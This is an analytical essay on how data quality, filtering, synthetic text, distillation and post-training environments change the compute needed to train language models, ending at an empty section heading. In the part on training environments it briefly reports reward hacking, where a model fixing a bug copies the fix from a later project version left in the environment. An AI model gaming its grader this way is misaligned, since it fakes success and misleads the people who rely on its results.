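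Even the 2.7x is measured against a mix of 40% Nemotron-Synth and 60% RedPajama, not Nemotron-Synth alone. DatologyAI also made BeyondWeb from pages it had selected with its own methods. In a smaller experiment with 1-billion-parameter models, BeyondWeb scored 50.4, which was 4.9 points above selected web pages alone (45.5) and 1.2 points above selected pages plus rewritten copies of such pages (49.2).

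DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results. In *BeyondWeb*, the post that announced the collection, the company describes its curation platform as its product and invites firms that want to train models faster to get in touch. This is a good reason to want an independent test, though it isn't evidence against the numbers. In the company's favour, it tuned its training settings only on RedPajama, which would tend to help the baseline.

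The multipliers are ratios of training tokens, so they leave out the compute needed to write the synthetic text. We can estimate that cost. A model with P parameters uses about 2P operations for each token it reads or writes. If it reads one token for every token it writes, producing T tokens takes about 4PT operations, and training a model with N parameters on them takes 6NT. Writing the text therefore adds this fraction to the cost of training:

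4PT / 6NT = 2P / 3N

DatologyAI found little benefit from using a rewriting model larger than 3 billion parameters. If a model of that size wrote all the text for the 8-billion-parameter run, and the developer kept all of it, total compute would rise by 25% and the 7.7x gain would fall to about 6.2x. For a 1-billion-parameter model, writing the text would take twice as much compute as training on it. But a developer can reuse the text in many training runs, so whether to count this compute depends on how many runs share the text.

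### Choosing text that resembles the test

People who build datasets already tailor them to benchmarks indirectly when they choose filters by benchmark score. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team at Apple did this directly by selecting web pages that resemble benchmark questions. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has three steps.

A program converts about 14,000 benchmark questions and 10 million web pages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. The team then ranks the pages by their similarity to each question and gives each page its best rank across all the questions. A page makes the top 10% only if it is among the roughly 200 pages closest to at least one question. Finally, the team trains a simple classifier to recognise those top pages and uses it to score the billions of pages that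 were not in the sample.

By default, the team kept the best-scoring 10% of tokens. They trained models on this selection and on other selections from the same pool of web pages, using between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, and tested them on the ten benchmarks that supplied the questions. BETR's multiplier was 4.7x compared with training on the whole pool, but 1.8x compared with training on the pages that the DCLM-Baseline classifier selects. In a second pool, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, it was again 4.7x over the whole pool, but 2.5x over the DCLM-Baseline selection and 2.8x over Nvidia's own. The paper's headline figure of 2.1x lies between the two DCLM-Baseline results of 1.8x and 2.5x.

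The multipliers differ even more from test to test. These are for the first pool, with the whole pool as the baseline:

| Test | DCLM-Baseline | BETR, aimed at these tests | BETR, aimed at 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2x | 17.9x | 13.5x |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 5.7x | 5.7x | 7.9x |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 1.0x | 9.7x | 0.5x |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 1.7x | 1.9x | 1.5x |
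| Average score on all ten tests | 2.6x | 4.7x | 3.1x |

Measured against the same baseline, DCLM-Baseline saves 90% of the compute on school science but none on everyday physical tasks. The 0.5x for PIQA, a test of such tasks, means that a model needed twice as much compute as it would have with no selection. The Apple team suggests that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular pages. Facts about photosynthesis are mostly on pages about biology, whereas nearly any well-written page helps a model learn what pronouns refer to.

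The reported gain also depends on how results are averaged. The 4.7x in the last row comes from averaging the ten scores first and then finding how much compute each dataset needs to reach a given average. Taking the plain average of the ten separate multipliers gives 6.5x for the same models.

### What happens on other tests

The Apple team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first pool and tested them on 39 more benchmarks to see whether the gains came with worse results on other tasks.

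| Selection | Ten main tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten main tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Selecting data to target the ten main tests raised their average by 3.2 points but did not raise the average of the other 39. The score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, fell from 22.5 to 20.8. The loss was smaller in the Nemotron-CC pool, where the same method still scored 3.5 points higher on the other tests than the whole pool did, but 1.9 points lower than DCLM-Baseline.

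The trade-off was larger when pages were selected for a single test. In shorter runs, selecting pages for PIQA gave the best PIQA score, 82.6%, but left MMLU at 27.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Selecting pages for MMLU raised the MMLU score to 53.0% but lowered PIQA to 74.1%.

Selecting pages for a wide range of tests works much better. Training on pages that the team selected for the 39 other tests gave slightly better results on the ten main tests than training on DCLM-Baseline did. Performance on the ten main tests didn't improve as the number of target tests rose from one to five, but it rose steadily after that. So some of what looks like tuning to tests is a real improvement in general ability. How much depends on how varied the target tests are, which readers can't tell from a multiplier alone.

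Patel and Han's 12.0x might likewise have been much higher or lower with a different set of tests.

### Targeting is different from contamination

Selecting biology pages for training because a test covers biology is like studying the syllabus. Contamination is more like seeing the exam in advance, because the training text contains the test questions or close copies of them, and the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

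The Apple team took several precautions against contamination. Benchmarks usually come with separate training and test questions, and for the main results the team used only the training questions to select pages. It did not add the questions to the training text. In the first pool, the team also removed passages that shared runs of 8 to 13 words with the test questions.

They then measured how much these precautions mattered. Using the test questions to select pages gave an average score of 62.4, against 62.3 using the training questions. Leaving the matching passages in gave 62.5, against 62.3 with them removed. Scores from ten otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so these differences are probably noise. Even the top-ranked pages had a similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest question, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the selected pages weren't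 near-copies of the questions.

But matching runs of words can't catch paraphrased questions. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten text, so the team did not try to remove test questions from it. Leaked questions in that pool would help the baselines too, but a method that selects pages similar to the tests might pick more of them. The 1.8x from the first pool is therefore better protected against contamination than the 2.5x and 2.8x from Nemotron-CC.

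Li and colleagues earlier removed passages matching two benchmarks from DCLM-Baseline, and scores did not fall. Together, these checks suggest that copied test questions explain little of the measured gain from filtering public English web pages. They don't show whether the same is true of private datasets, or of synthetic text written by a model that may have seen the tests.

### Strict filters lose their advantage as compute grows

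The 10% that the Apple team kept by default was a convention, so they also tried keeping 3%, 30% and all of Nemotron-CC. For each choice they trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. They used the results to predict scores at each compute budget, assuming the best model size for that budget. With a small budget, keeping only the top 3% gave the highest scores. Lighter filters overtook it as compute grew, and the best share to keep roughly followed this formula:

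F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute in FLOP. The team repeated the exercise in the first pool and found a slower shift, F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14. The two formulas give:

| Training compute | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of the first pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² FLOP | 13% | 7% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | 14% |

If we extend the formulas until they reach 100%, filtering stops being worthwhile at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Nemotron-CC and about 10³⁰ FLOP for the first pool. Both figures are very uncertain, because the largest of these runs used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the team warns that another kind of curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. Rounding in the published exponent alone could change the second figure by a factor of ten in either direction. Still, the formulas show how much the answer can depend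 on the pool. Nvidia had already removed near-duplicates from Nemotron-CC and rewritten much of it, which may be why less of it needs filtering out.

A strict filter can therefore have a large multiplier in a small experiment and a multiplier below 1 in a large one. Patel and Han measured their 12.0x with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that data quality matters less for larger models. But a developer with more compute can keep the same ranking of pages and lower the cutoff. The Apple team's top 10% beat the whole pool at every budget from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, so a looser filter can still be better than none at larger budgets.

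### When no filter is the best filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked instead how good a model each dataset could produce if compute were unlimited and only the supply of text were fixed. Filtering is at a disadvantage under those conditions because it throws text away.

The Stanford researchers could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of it. They applied five filters to the sample. Keeping only English pages left 28% of it, the filters behind RefinedWeb left 13%, and those behind DCLM-Baseline left 2%. Removing repetitive pages left about half, as did removing pages without common English words. The researchers then trained models of different sizes on each version of the sample, for many passes, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with each.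 They measured loss on three other collections: C4, a set of educational web pages, and a set of synthetic texts.

The raw sample did worst with little compute and best with a lot. To do best, it needed both a large enough model and enough training. With a 15-million-parameter model, it showed no sign of ever catching up with four of the five filtered versions. With 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five. The lowest loss in these runs, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample. If the filtered versions could never reach that loss, the compute multiplier would have no finite value.

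A 2% sample contains only about 14 million tokens, which is very little to train on. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the raw sample still did better. They relied mainly on loss, which can miss the benefits of better data. Results on three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier.

They also deliberately added junk to the training data. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with extra web pages whose words were in random order than without them, though they did not train the run with the most junk long enough to tell whether it would improve too. The shuffled pages came from outside the sample, so they still held some information about which words occur together. Random strings of letters contain no such information, and they did less harm to larger models.

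A simple mathematical model in the paper offers an explanation. Suppose a linear network has to learn several separate tasks, some useful and some junk, and has room for r patterns. Its lowest possible error is

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where σⱼ is the strength of the j-th strongest pattern in the data. A small network has to leave out the weaker patterns, and a strong junk pattern can take the place of a useful one. Once the network has room for every pattern, the extra terms disappear and the junk does no harm. Real language models are far more complicated, but they may have a similar way of keeping junk apart from useful text.

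This explanation doesn't cover text that is wrong rather than useless. If a model often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France, Mohri and colleagues expect it to learn that. They had a language model check whether pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects supported or contradicted the right answers. On average, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one.

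### How the projection reaches 10³⁰ FLOP

Mohri and colleagues drew larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens, and compared raw text with RefinedWeb only, to estimate when raw text would give better results at full scale. For each model size and sample size, they recorded how much training on raw text it took to beat the best RefinedWeb result. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through a 2-billion-token sample, and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer passes.

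The crossing point therefore depends on both model size and sample size, so they needed a rule linking the two in order to extrapolate. They tried two rules, one using 600 training tokens per parameter and the other using four passes through the text. For each rule, they fitted a curve to the compute at which raw text performs better and extended it to 240 trillion tokens. Both curves reached about 10³⁰ FLOP at that size.

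That agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the two rules imply very different models. By C ≈ 6ND, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on the archive 42 times, while four passes implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both curves also extrapolate from the same experiments to 24,000 times as much text, and they cover only dense transformers, without synthetic data or post-training.

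Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the projected crossing would take 2,000 times as much compute. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is the bottleneck, so the projection doesn't contradict the gains others have measured from filtering at today's compute budgets.

The word "unfiltered" also has different meanings in the two studies. Mohri and colleagues use it for raw text from Common Crawl and treat RefinedWeb as one of the filters. The Apple team's first pool had already been through the RefinedWeb filters, so their "unfiltered" baseline is close to what Mohri and colleagues call filtered. The two projections of about 10³⁰ FLOP therefore concern different stages of filtering, and their similarity is probably a coincidence.

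### Overtrained models and repeated text

Patel and Han suggest, without testing it, that strict filtering does more harm to overtrained models, which read far more text than is optimal for their size. But the experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* seem to point the other way. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters and only the number of training tokens D growing, the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep rose slowly:

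F = 0.26 × D^0.13

For 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a recent model, this gives 13%. The earlier formula, which lets model size grow with the amount of training text, gives 35% for the same compute. So it seems the overtrained model should have the stricter filter.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is repeated training data. The Apple team's formulas assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. Even the top 3% of Nemotron-CC contains 189 billion tokens, and the team's longest run in this analysis used 152 billion, so no model had to train on the same text twice. A run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat text.

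| Share of Nemotron-CC kept | Distinct tokens | Passes in a 15-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.19 trillion | 79 |
| 13% | 0.82 trillion | 18 |
| 30% | 1.9 trillion | 8 |
| 100% | 6.3 trillion | 2.4 |

Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text. Staying within four passes would mean keeping about 60% of Nemotron-CC, far more than the 13% that looks best when text is unlimited. Patel and Han warned of this problem when they wrote that aggressive filtering would require dozens of passes. The conflict between filtering aggressively and limiting repetition nearly disappears with a larger pool. The Apple team's first pool holds 24 trillion tokens, though many are near-duplicates. Four passes through its top 16% would be enough.

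A little repetition doesn't seem to cancel the benefit of filtering. The Apple team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens from the top 10% of Nemotron-CC, which must have taken more than two passes through that text. The model still scored 2.6 points higher on the ten target tests than one trained on the whole pool.

An overtrained model is small for the amount of text it reads, so it has less room for junk. This favours a stricter filter, whereas repeating a limited supply of text favours a looser one. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, an 80-million-parameter model trained on a small sample eventually did better on raw text than on RefinedWeb. They predicted that with the 10-billion-token sample it never would, however long it trained. A 1-billion-parameter model did better on raw text at both sample sizes. Neither team varied the filter for a large overtrained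 model that was short of fresh text, so repetition is a good but unproven explanation for the disagreement.

### Comparing two multipliers

The main results can be set side by side with the conditions behind them.

| Multiplier | New data | Baseline | Compute and model size | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0x | UltraFineWeb | OpenWebText, from 2019 | 10¹⁹ FLOP, best size | Ten easy benchmarks |
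| 7.7x | BeyondWeb | RedPajama | Up to 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 8 billion parameters | 14 benchmarks |
| 2.7x | BeyondWeb | Nemotron-Synth mixed with RedPajama | Up to 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 8 billion parameters | 14 benchmarks |
| 4.7x | BETR | Lightly filtered web pages | 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, best size | The ten benchmarks it targets |
| 1.8x | BETR | DCLM-Baseline | 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, best size | The ten benchmarks it targets |

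Some of these gains can be multiplied together. On the Apple team's tests, DCLM-Baseline is worth 2.6x over lightly filtered pages and BETR is worth 1.8x over DCLM-Baseline. Their product matches the 4.7x that BETR is worth over lightly filtered pages, because the pool, tests and budgets are the same throughout. Patel and Han's 12.0x and BeyondWeb's 7.7x can't be multiplied in this way, because the first comparison ends with UltraFineWeb and the second starts from RedPajama.

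Model size also affects the reported gain. DatologyAI kept its model at 8 billion parameters, so the BeyondWeb version that matched RedPajama trained on only about three tokens per parameter. The Apple team found that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter was best in its own runs. A smaller model trained on more of BeyondWeb might have reached the same score with less compute, in which case 7.7x understates the saving available to a developer who can choose the model's size.

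To compare two multipliers, a reader needs to know what each baseline contained, including how much filtering had already been applied to an "unfiltered" one. The reader also needs to know which tests produced the score and whether anyone selected the data with those tests in mind. The compute budget, the model size, and the number of times the same text was repeated in training determine how far the result applies to larger runs. For synthetic data, it also matters whether the multiplier accounts for the compute used to generate the data.

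## Are capable small models the result of better data or of longer training?

A model can be small in parameters without being small in training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and scores 69.4% on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, after fine-tuning. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and scored about 44%. It is tempting to credit the whole difference to better data, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI used about 300 billion for GPT-3, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives as the usual amount for large models of that time. By C ≈ 6ND:

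Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3: 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The smaller model took more than twice as much compute to train as the larger one. Longer training can therefore explain why a model does so much with few parameters, but not why a model needs less training compute, because training on more tokens takes more compute.

### What longer training buys

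Meta overtrained its first LLaMA models in 2023 to make them cheaper to run, and other developers soon did the same. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 627 billion tokens, although 54 billion would have made the best use of training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its smaller models "for much longer than is compute-optimal" and that they outperform compute-optimal models that cost the same to run.

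The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit was wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published chart and obtained:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this formula to models of different sizes, as if they all used the same kind of text.

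| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 2.157 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.022 |
| 34 billion | 640 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.022 |
| 175 billion (like GPT-3) | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.009 |

The first row is close to the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Training the same model on 94 times as much text lowers its loss by 0.135, almost to that of a model of GPT-3's size. So if loss were all that mattered, longer training could explain nearly all of the 22-fold reduction in parameters.

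But the 34-billion-parameter model in the third row reaches the same loss as the overtrained 8-billion-parameter model with less than a fifth of the training compute. Overtraining the smaller model takes an extra 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Because it uses less compute per token when run, it makes up the difference after users have put about 11 trillion tokens through it. The returns from overtraining also diminish quickly. By this formula, no amount of text would bring an 8-billion-parameter model below a loss of about 1.99, and matching the last row exactly would take roughly 69 trillion tokens.

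### What the formula leaves out

The original Chinchilla runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is a thirtyfold extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) tests several such formulas. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla form's error was 2.6 times as large when extrapolated to more tokens as within the fitted range. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that reliable extrapolation requires runs with a wide range of tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

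Which model is predicted to do better also depends on the choice of coefficients. The original ones give a loss of 1.944 for the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and 1.976 for the model of GPT-3's size, which reverses their order. We can therefore say that the two losses should be close, but not which should be lower.

More importantly, the formula predicts loss on one kind of text, not benchmark scores, and it has no term for data quality. If longer training only lets an 8-billion-parameter model match GPT-3, most of Llama 3 8B's roughly 25-point lead on MMLU must come from something else. Better data is an obvious candidate, but the formula can't separate its effect from those of fine-tuning or improvements to the transformer.

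Meta kept Llama 3's architecture close to Llama 2's and attributes the gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs. About a quarter of Llama 3's training tokens were mathematics and reasoning text, and another 17% were code. Meta also used Llama 2 to judge the quality of web pages and trained classifiers on those judgements. It does not estimate how much each change contributed.

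*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows how sensitive small models can be to training data that closely matches a test. Meta added practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks to the last phase of training, called annealing, in which the size of each training step shrinks towards zero. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and by 6.4% on the harder MATH benchmark. The 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta left these questions out of the final annealing data, so they don't explain the published scores. But the result means that comparing small models can exaggerate how much the same data would help a large one.

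### The Phi dispute

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to make small models capable through their training data. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) described phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. Microsoft trained it on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and related text from the web, and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, and beat StarCoder, an open coding model with about 15 billion parameters.

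Phi-1, a small model, was trained for four days on eight A100 chips. Even at full theoretical speed, the chips could have done at most about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. This is about 1/800 of what Llama 3 8B used, so longer training can't explain phi-1's capabilities.

Critics suspected that the exercises were too similar to HumanEval, which had been public since 2021, so GPT-3.5 could have seen it and written similar problems. The Microsoft researchers had already checked for this. They removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, more than 40% of the set in the strictest version, and retrained the model, which still beat StarCoder. They also had colleagues who had not seen the exercises write 50 unusual new problems, and phi-1 did well on those too.

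Later Phi models raised the same suspicion. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. The Phi models were among those that scored consistently worse on the new problems than on the old ones, though they still solved many of the new ones.

I think the Microsoft tests make simple copying an unlikely explanation for phi-1's result. They don't answer the broader complaint that its training data resembled the test. A model trained on short, self-contained exercises ought to do well on a test made of them. The reduction in compute may be real for that kind of task but much smaller for others, such as finding a fault in a large, untidy program.

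Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Because they calculate compute as 6ND, the estimate counts the compute used to train Microsoft's models but leaves out the compute for the models that generated some of the training data.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Phi-1 was trained partly on text generated by GPT-3.5, so its success was also a case of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output. Distillation can improve the student without longer training or better human-written text. The teacher can provide a worked explanation or its probabilities for every possible next token, whereas a web page shows only the word its author chose.

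Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 report includes a fairly direct test. The Qwen team continued training the same version of its 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest to 67.6%, while learning from a larger Qwen3 model raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the GPU time. That GPU time excludes the compute Alibaba had already spent on the larger model.

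How much this matters depends on the number of students. DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used for its teacher, BERT, but that saving disappears if it has to bear the teacher's whole cost. A fairer method shares the cost among all the students:

cost per student = student's training + (teacher's training ÷ number of students)

If ten students like DistilBERT shared one teacher, each would take 13% of BERT's compute, 3% for its own training and 10% as its share of BERT's, a reduction of about 7.7x. With a hundred students, each would take 4%, a reduction of 25x. Running the teacher to produce answers or probabilities takes some additional compute.

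Whether to count the teacher model's training compute depends on the purpose. A developer who already has a teacher does get the larger reduction in compute, but a study of how much compute a capability requires in the first place has to include the teacher. For Llama 3, Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. Training that model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 50 times as much as Llama 3 8B. Meta wanted the large model anyway, so it would be odd to attribute all of that compute to the small one, but leaving it all out understates the compute used to produce the small one.

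Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has been falling about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them. This is plausible, but he offers it as a hypothesis and has no experiment that separates the effect of distillation from those of better text or longer training.

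### The densing law

The best-known measure of progress in small models counts parameters rather than compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective number is how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same score. A 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 performs like a 27-billion-parameter reference model. To find these sizes, the team trained small reference models, fitted a curve from size to loss on benchmark answers, and then fitted a second curve from loss to score. The team needed larger existing models for the second curve, because most of the small ones did no better than guessing.

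Among 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* summarises the version of this analysis published in 2025, which covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the highest density grows about elevenfold a year.

Longer training can raise a model's density, so this is not an elevenfold yearly saving in training compute. The reference models are all trained on 1 trillion tokens, while developers can train the models under test on as many as they like. In the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Longer training alone would thus give the smaller model a density of about 2.9, even though it used five times as much compute as the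 larger one.

But longer training probably explains only part of the improvement. Meta trained the original LLaMA on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, already more than the reference amount, yet its density was below 0.1. By 2024 Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3, at least a thirtyfold rise. If longer training accounts for roughly a factor of three, a factor of about ten is left for better data, better architecture, distillation and training data that more closely resembles the tests. This comparison is rough because the two formulas measure loss on different text.

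Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more data and better data, but don't separate how much each contributed. They trained their reference models on the text used for MiniCPM-3-4B, which puts models trained on ordinary web pages at a disadvantage in the comparison. They excluded separately fine-tuned models, whose training examples may resemble the tests, but acknowledge that many developers now mix such examples into pretraining.

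Distillation does not reliably raise density either. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with the larger ones that developers had pruned or distilled them from, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The others, including the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, were less dense. The team suspects that developers hadn't trained these models for long enough. The comparison doesn't show that distillation failed to help them, because nobody trained the same small models without a teacher.

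### Better reasoning, but no more facts

The rise in density also depends on what the tests measure. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it has to store them. Among 100 open models, newer ones scored hardly better than older ones of the same size. The estimated rate of improvement was a tenth of what the densing law predicts, and not clearly different from zero.

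Scores on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of hard science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month among models of equal size, while scores on SimpleQA, a test of facts, barely moved.

This may not count against longer training, even though a model that reads more text meets each obscure fact more often and should remember more of them. Earlier work that Li cites puts a model's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If small models were already near this limit, neither longer training nor better data could have added much factual knowledge. Developers may also have filtered out pages containing obscure facts in favour of mathematics and code, which would offset any gain from reading more.

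Li's choice of questions may exaggerate how closely knowledge follows model size, because he dropped any question that a more capable model in his test group got wrong and a less capable one got right. Still, other tests also show the contrast between reasoning and recall, and it fits Beren Millidge's suspicion that newer models have lost little that anyone measures.

### Models that also save compute

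Only comparisons that hold compute fixed or let it fall can show whether small models have improved for reasons other than longer training. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run by a major developer that reached about 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the compute required fell about fiftyfold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. Longer training can't explain this drop, but better data, better methods, and teacher models whose compute isn't included in the total all could.

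With smaller developers included, the fall was about 8,000-fold. I put little weight on that figure because it depends on the single cheapest model that passes, and one model tuned closely to the test could produce it.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, holds training compute roughly equal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail for a rough check. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and training the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 210,000 hours comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, very close to GPT-3's total.

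gpt-oss-20b used about the same compute as GPT-3 but scores 85.3% on MMLU, against about 44% for GPT-3. Epoch AI got its estimate of 2x to 5x a year by converting this difference into compute, based on how scores relate to compute in GPT models without reasoning training. Over five years, those rates compound to 32x and about 3,100x.

That saving reflects almost everything that changed in five years. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token. Gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion, so GPT-3's training compute would have been enough to train it on about 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI describes the model's training text only as trillions of tokens with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. It also trained the model with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, and the model reasons before answering. Reducing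 its reasoning effort from high to low lowers its MMLU score only to 80.4%, so long reasoning explains little of its lead over GPT-3. But even the low setting benefits from the reinforcement learning.

Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best open models able to run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on an index of benchmark scores in 24 months. The models it lists include Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. But whether a model fits on a laptop depends on its size and how compactly it is stored, not on how long its developers trained it.

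Longer training is unlikely to keep producing such gains. Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the extra tokens should lower the loss by less than 0.01. If a model of this size does much better than Llama 3 8B, the reason is more likely to be different data, a teacher model or better post-training.

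## How much do expert-written data and training environments add after pretraining?

Patel and Han's experiment covers only pretraining, but much of the progress since 2024 has come from what developers do afterwards. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on math and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended this training to agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor over many steps. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

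The yearly rates estimated from past models don't fully cover this progress either. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says that developers publish too little about post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. The main yearly figure he knows of, 3x in an Anthropic safety policy, is an informal estimate that Anthropic doesn't explain.

### How a training environment is built

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and whatever determines their effects, such as a file system or a simulated application. Each task adds a prompt and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the attempt.

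To make a coding environment, a builder can take a snapshot of a real software project in which some tests fail, add the tools a programmer would use, and ask the model to fix the bug. The grader then reruns the tests. For office work, the builder might make a working copy of Excel and ask for a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. The Excel copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

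The model attempts each task many times. Common methods such as GRPO train the model by comparing these attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. One said developers might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

The grader also has to resist cheating, known as reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug may find the real fix in a later version of the project that the environment's builder forgot to remove. Preventing this takes many rounds of checking. Writing good tasks depends more on knowing the job than on knowing machine learning, so companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now sell environments too.

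### Data or algorithm?

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both rely on annotated data, which is a reason to count environments as data. Fine-tuning uses the annotated data as answers to copy, while reinforcement learning uses it to judge the model's own answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) instead counts better and more varied environments as a large part of recent algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning.

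Developers can also use an environment without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a model on records of successful attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the leaders tend to prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. An environment used this way is plainly a source of data, but it can't be separated from the training method when a model learns in it by trial and error.

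### What reasoning training was worth

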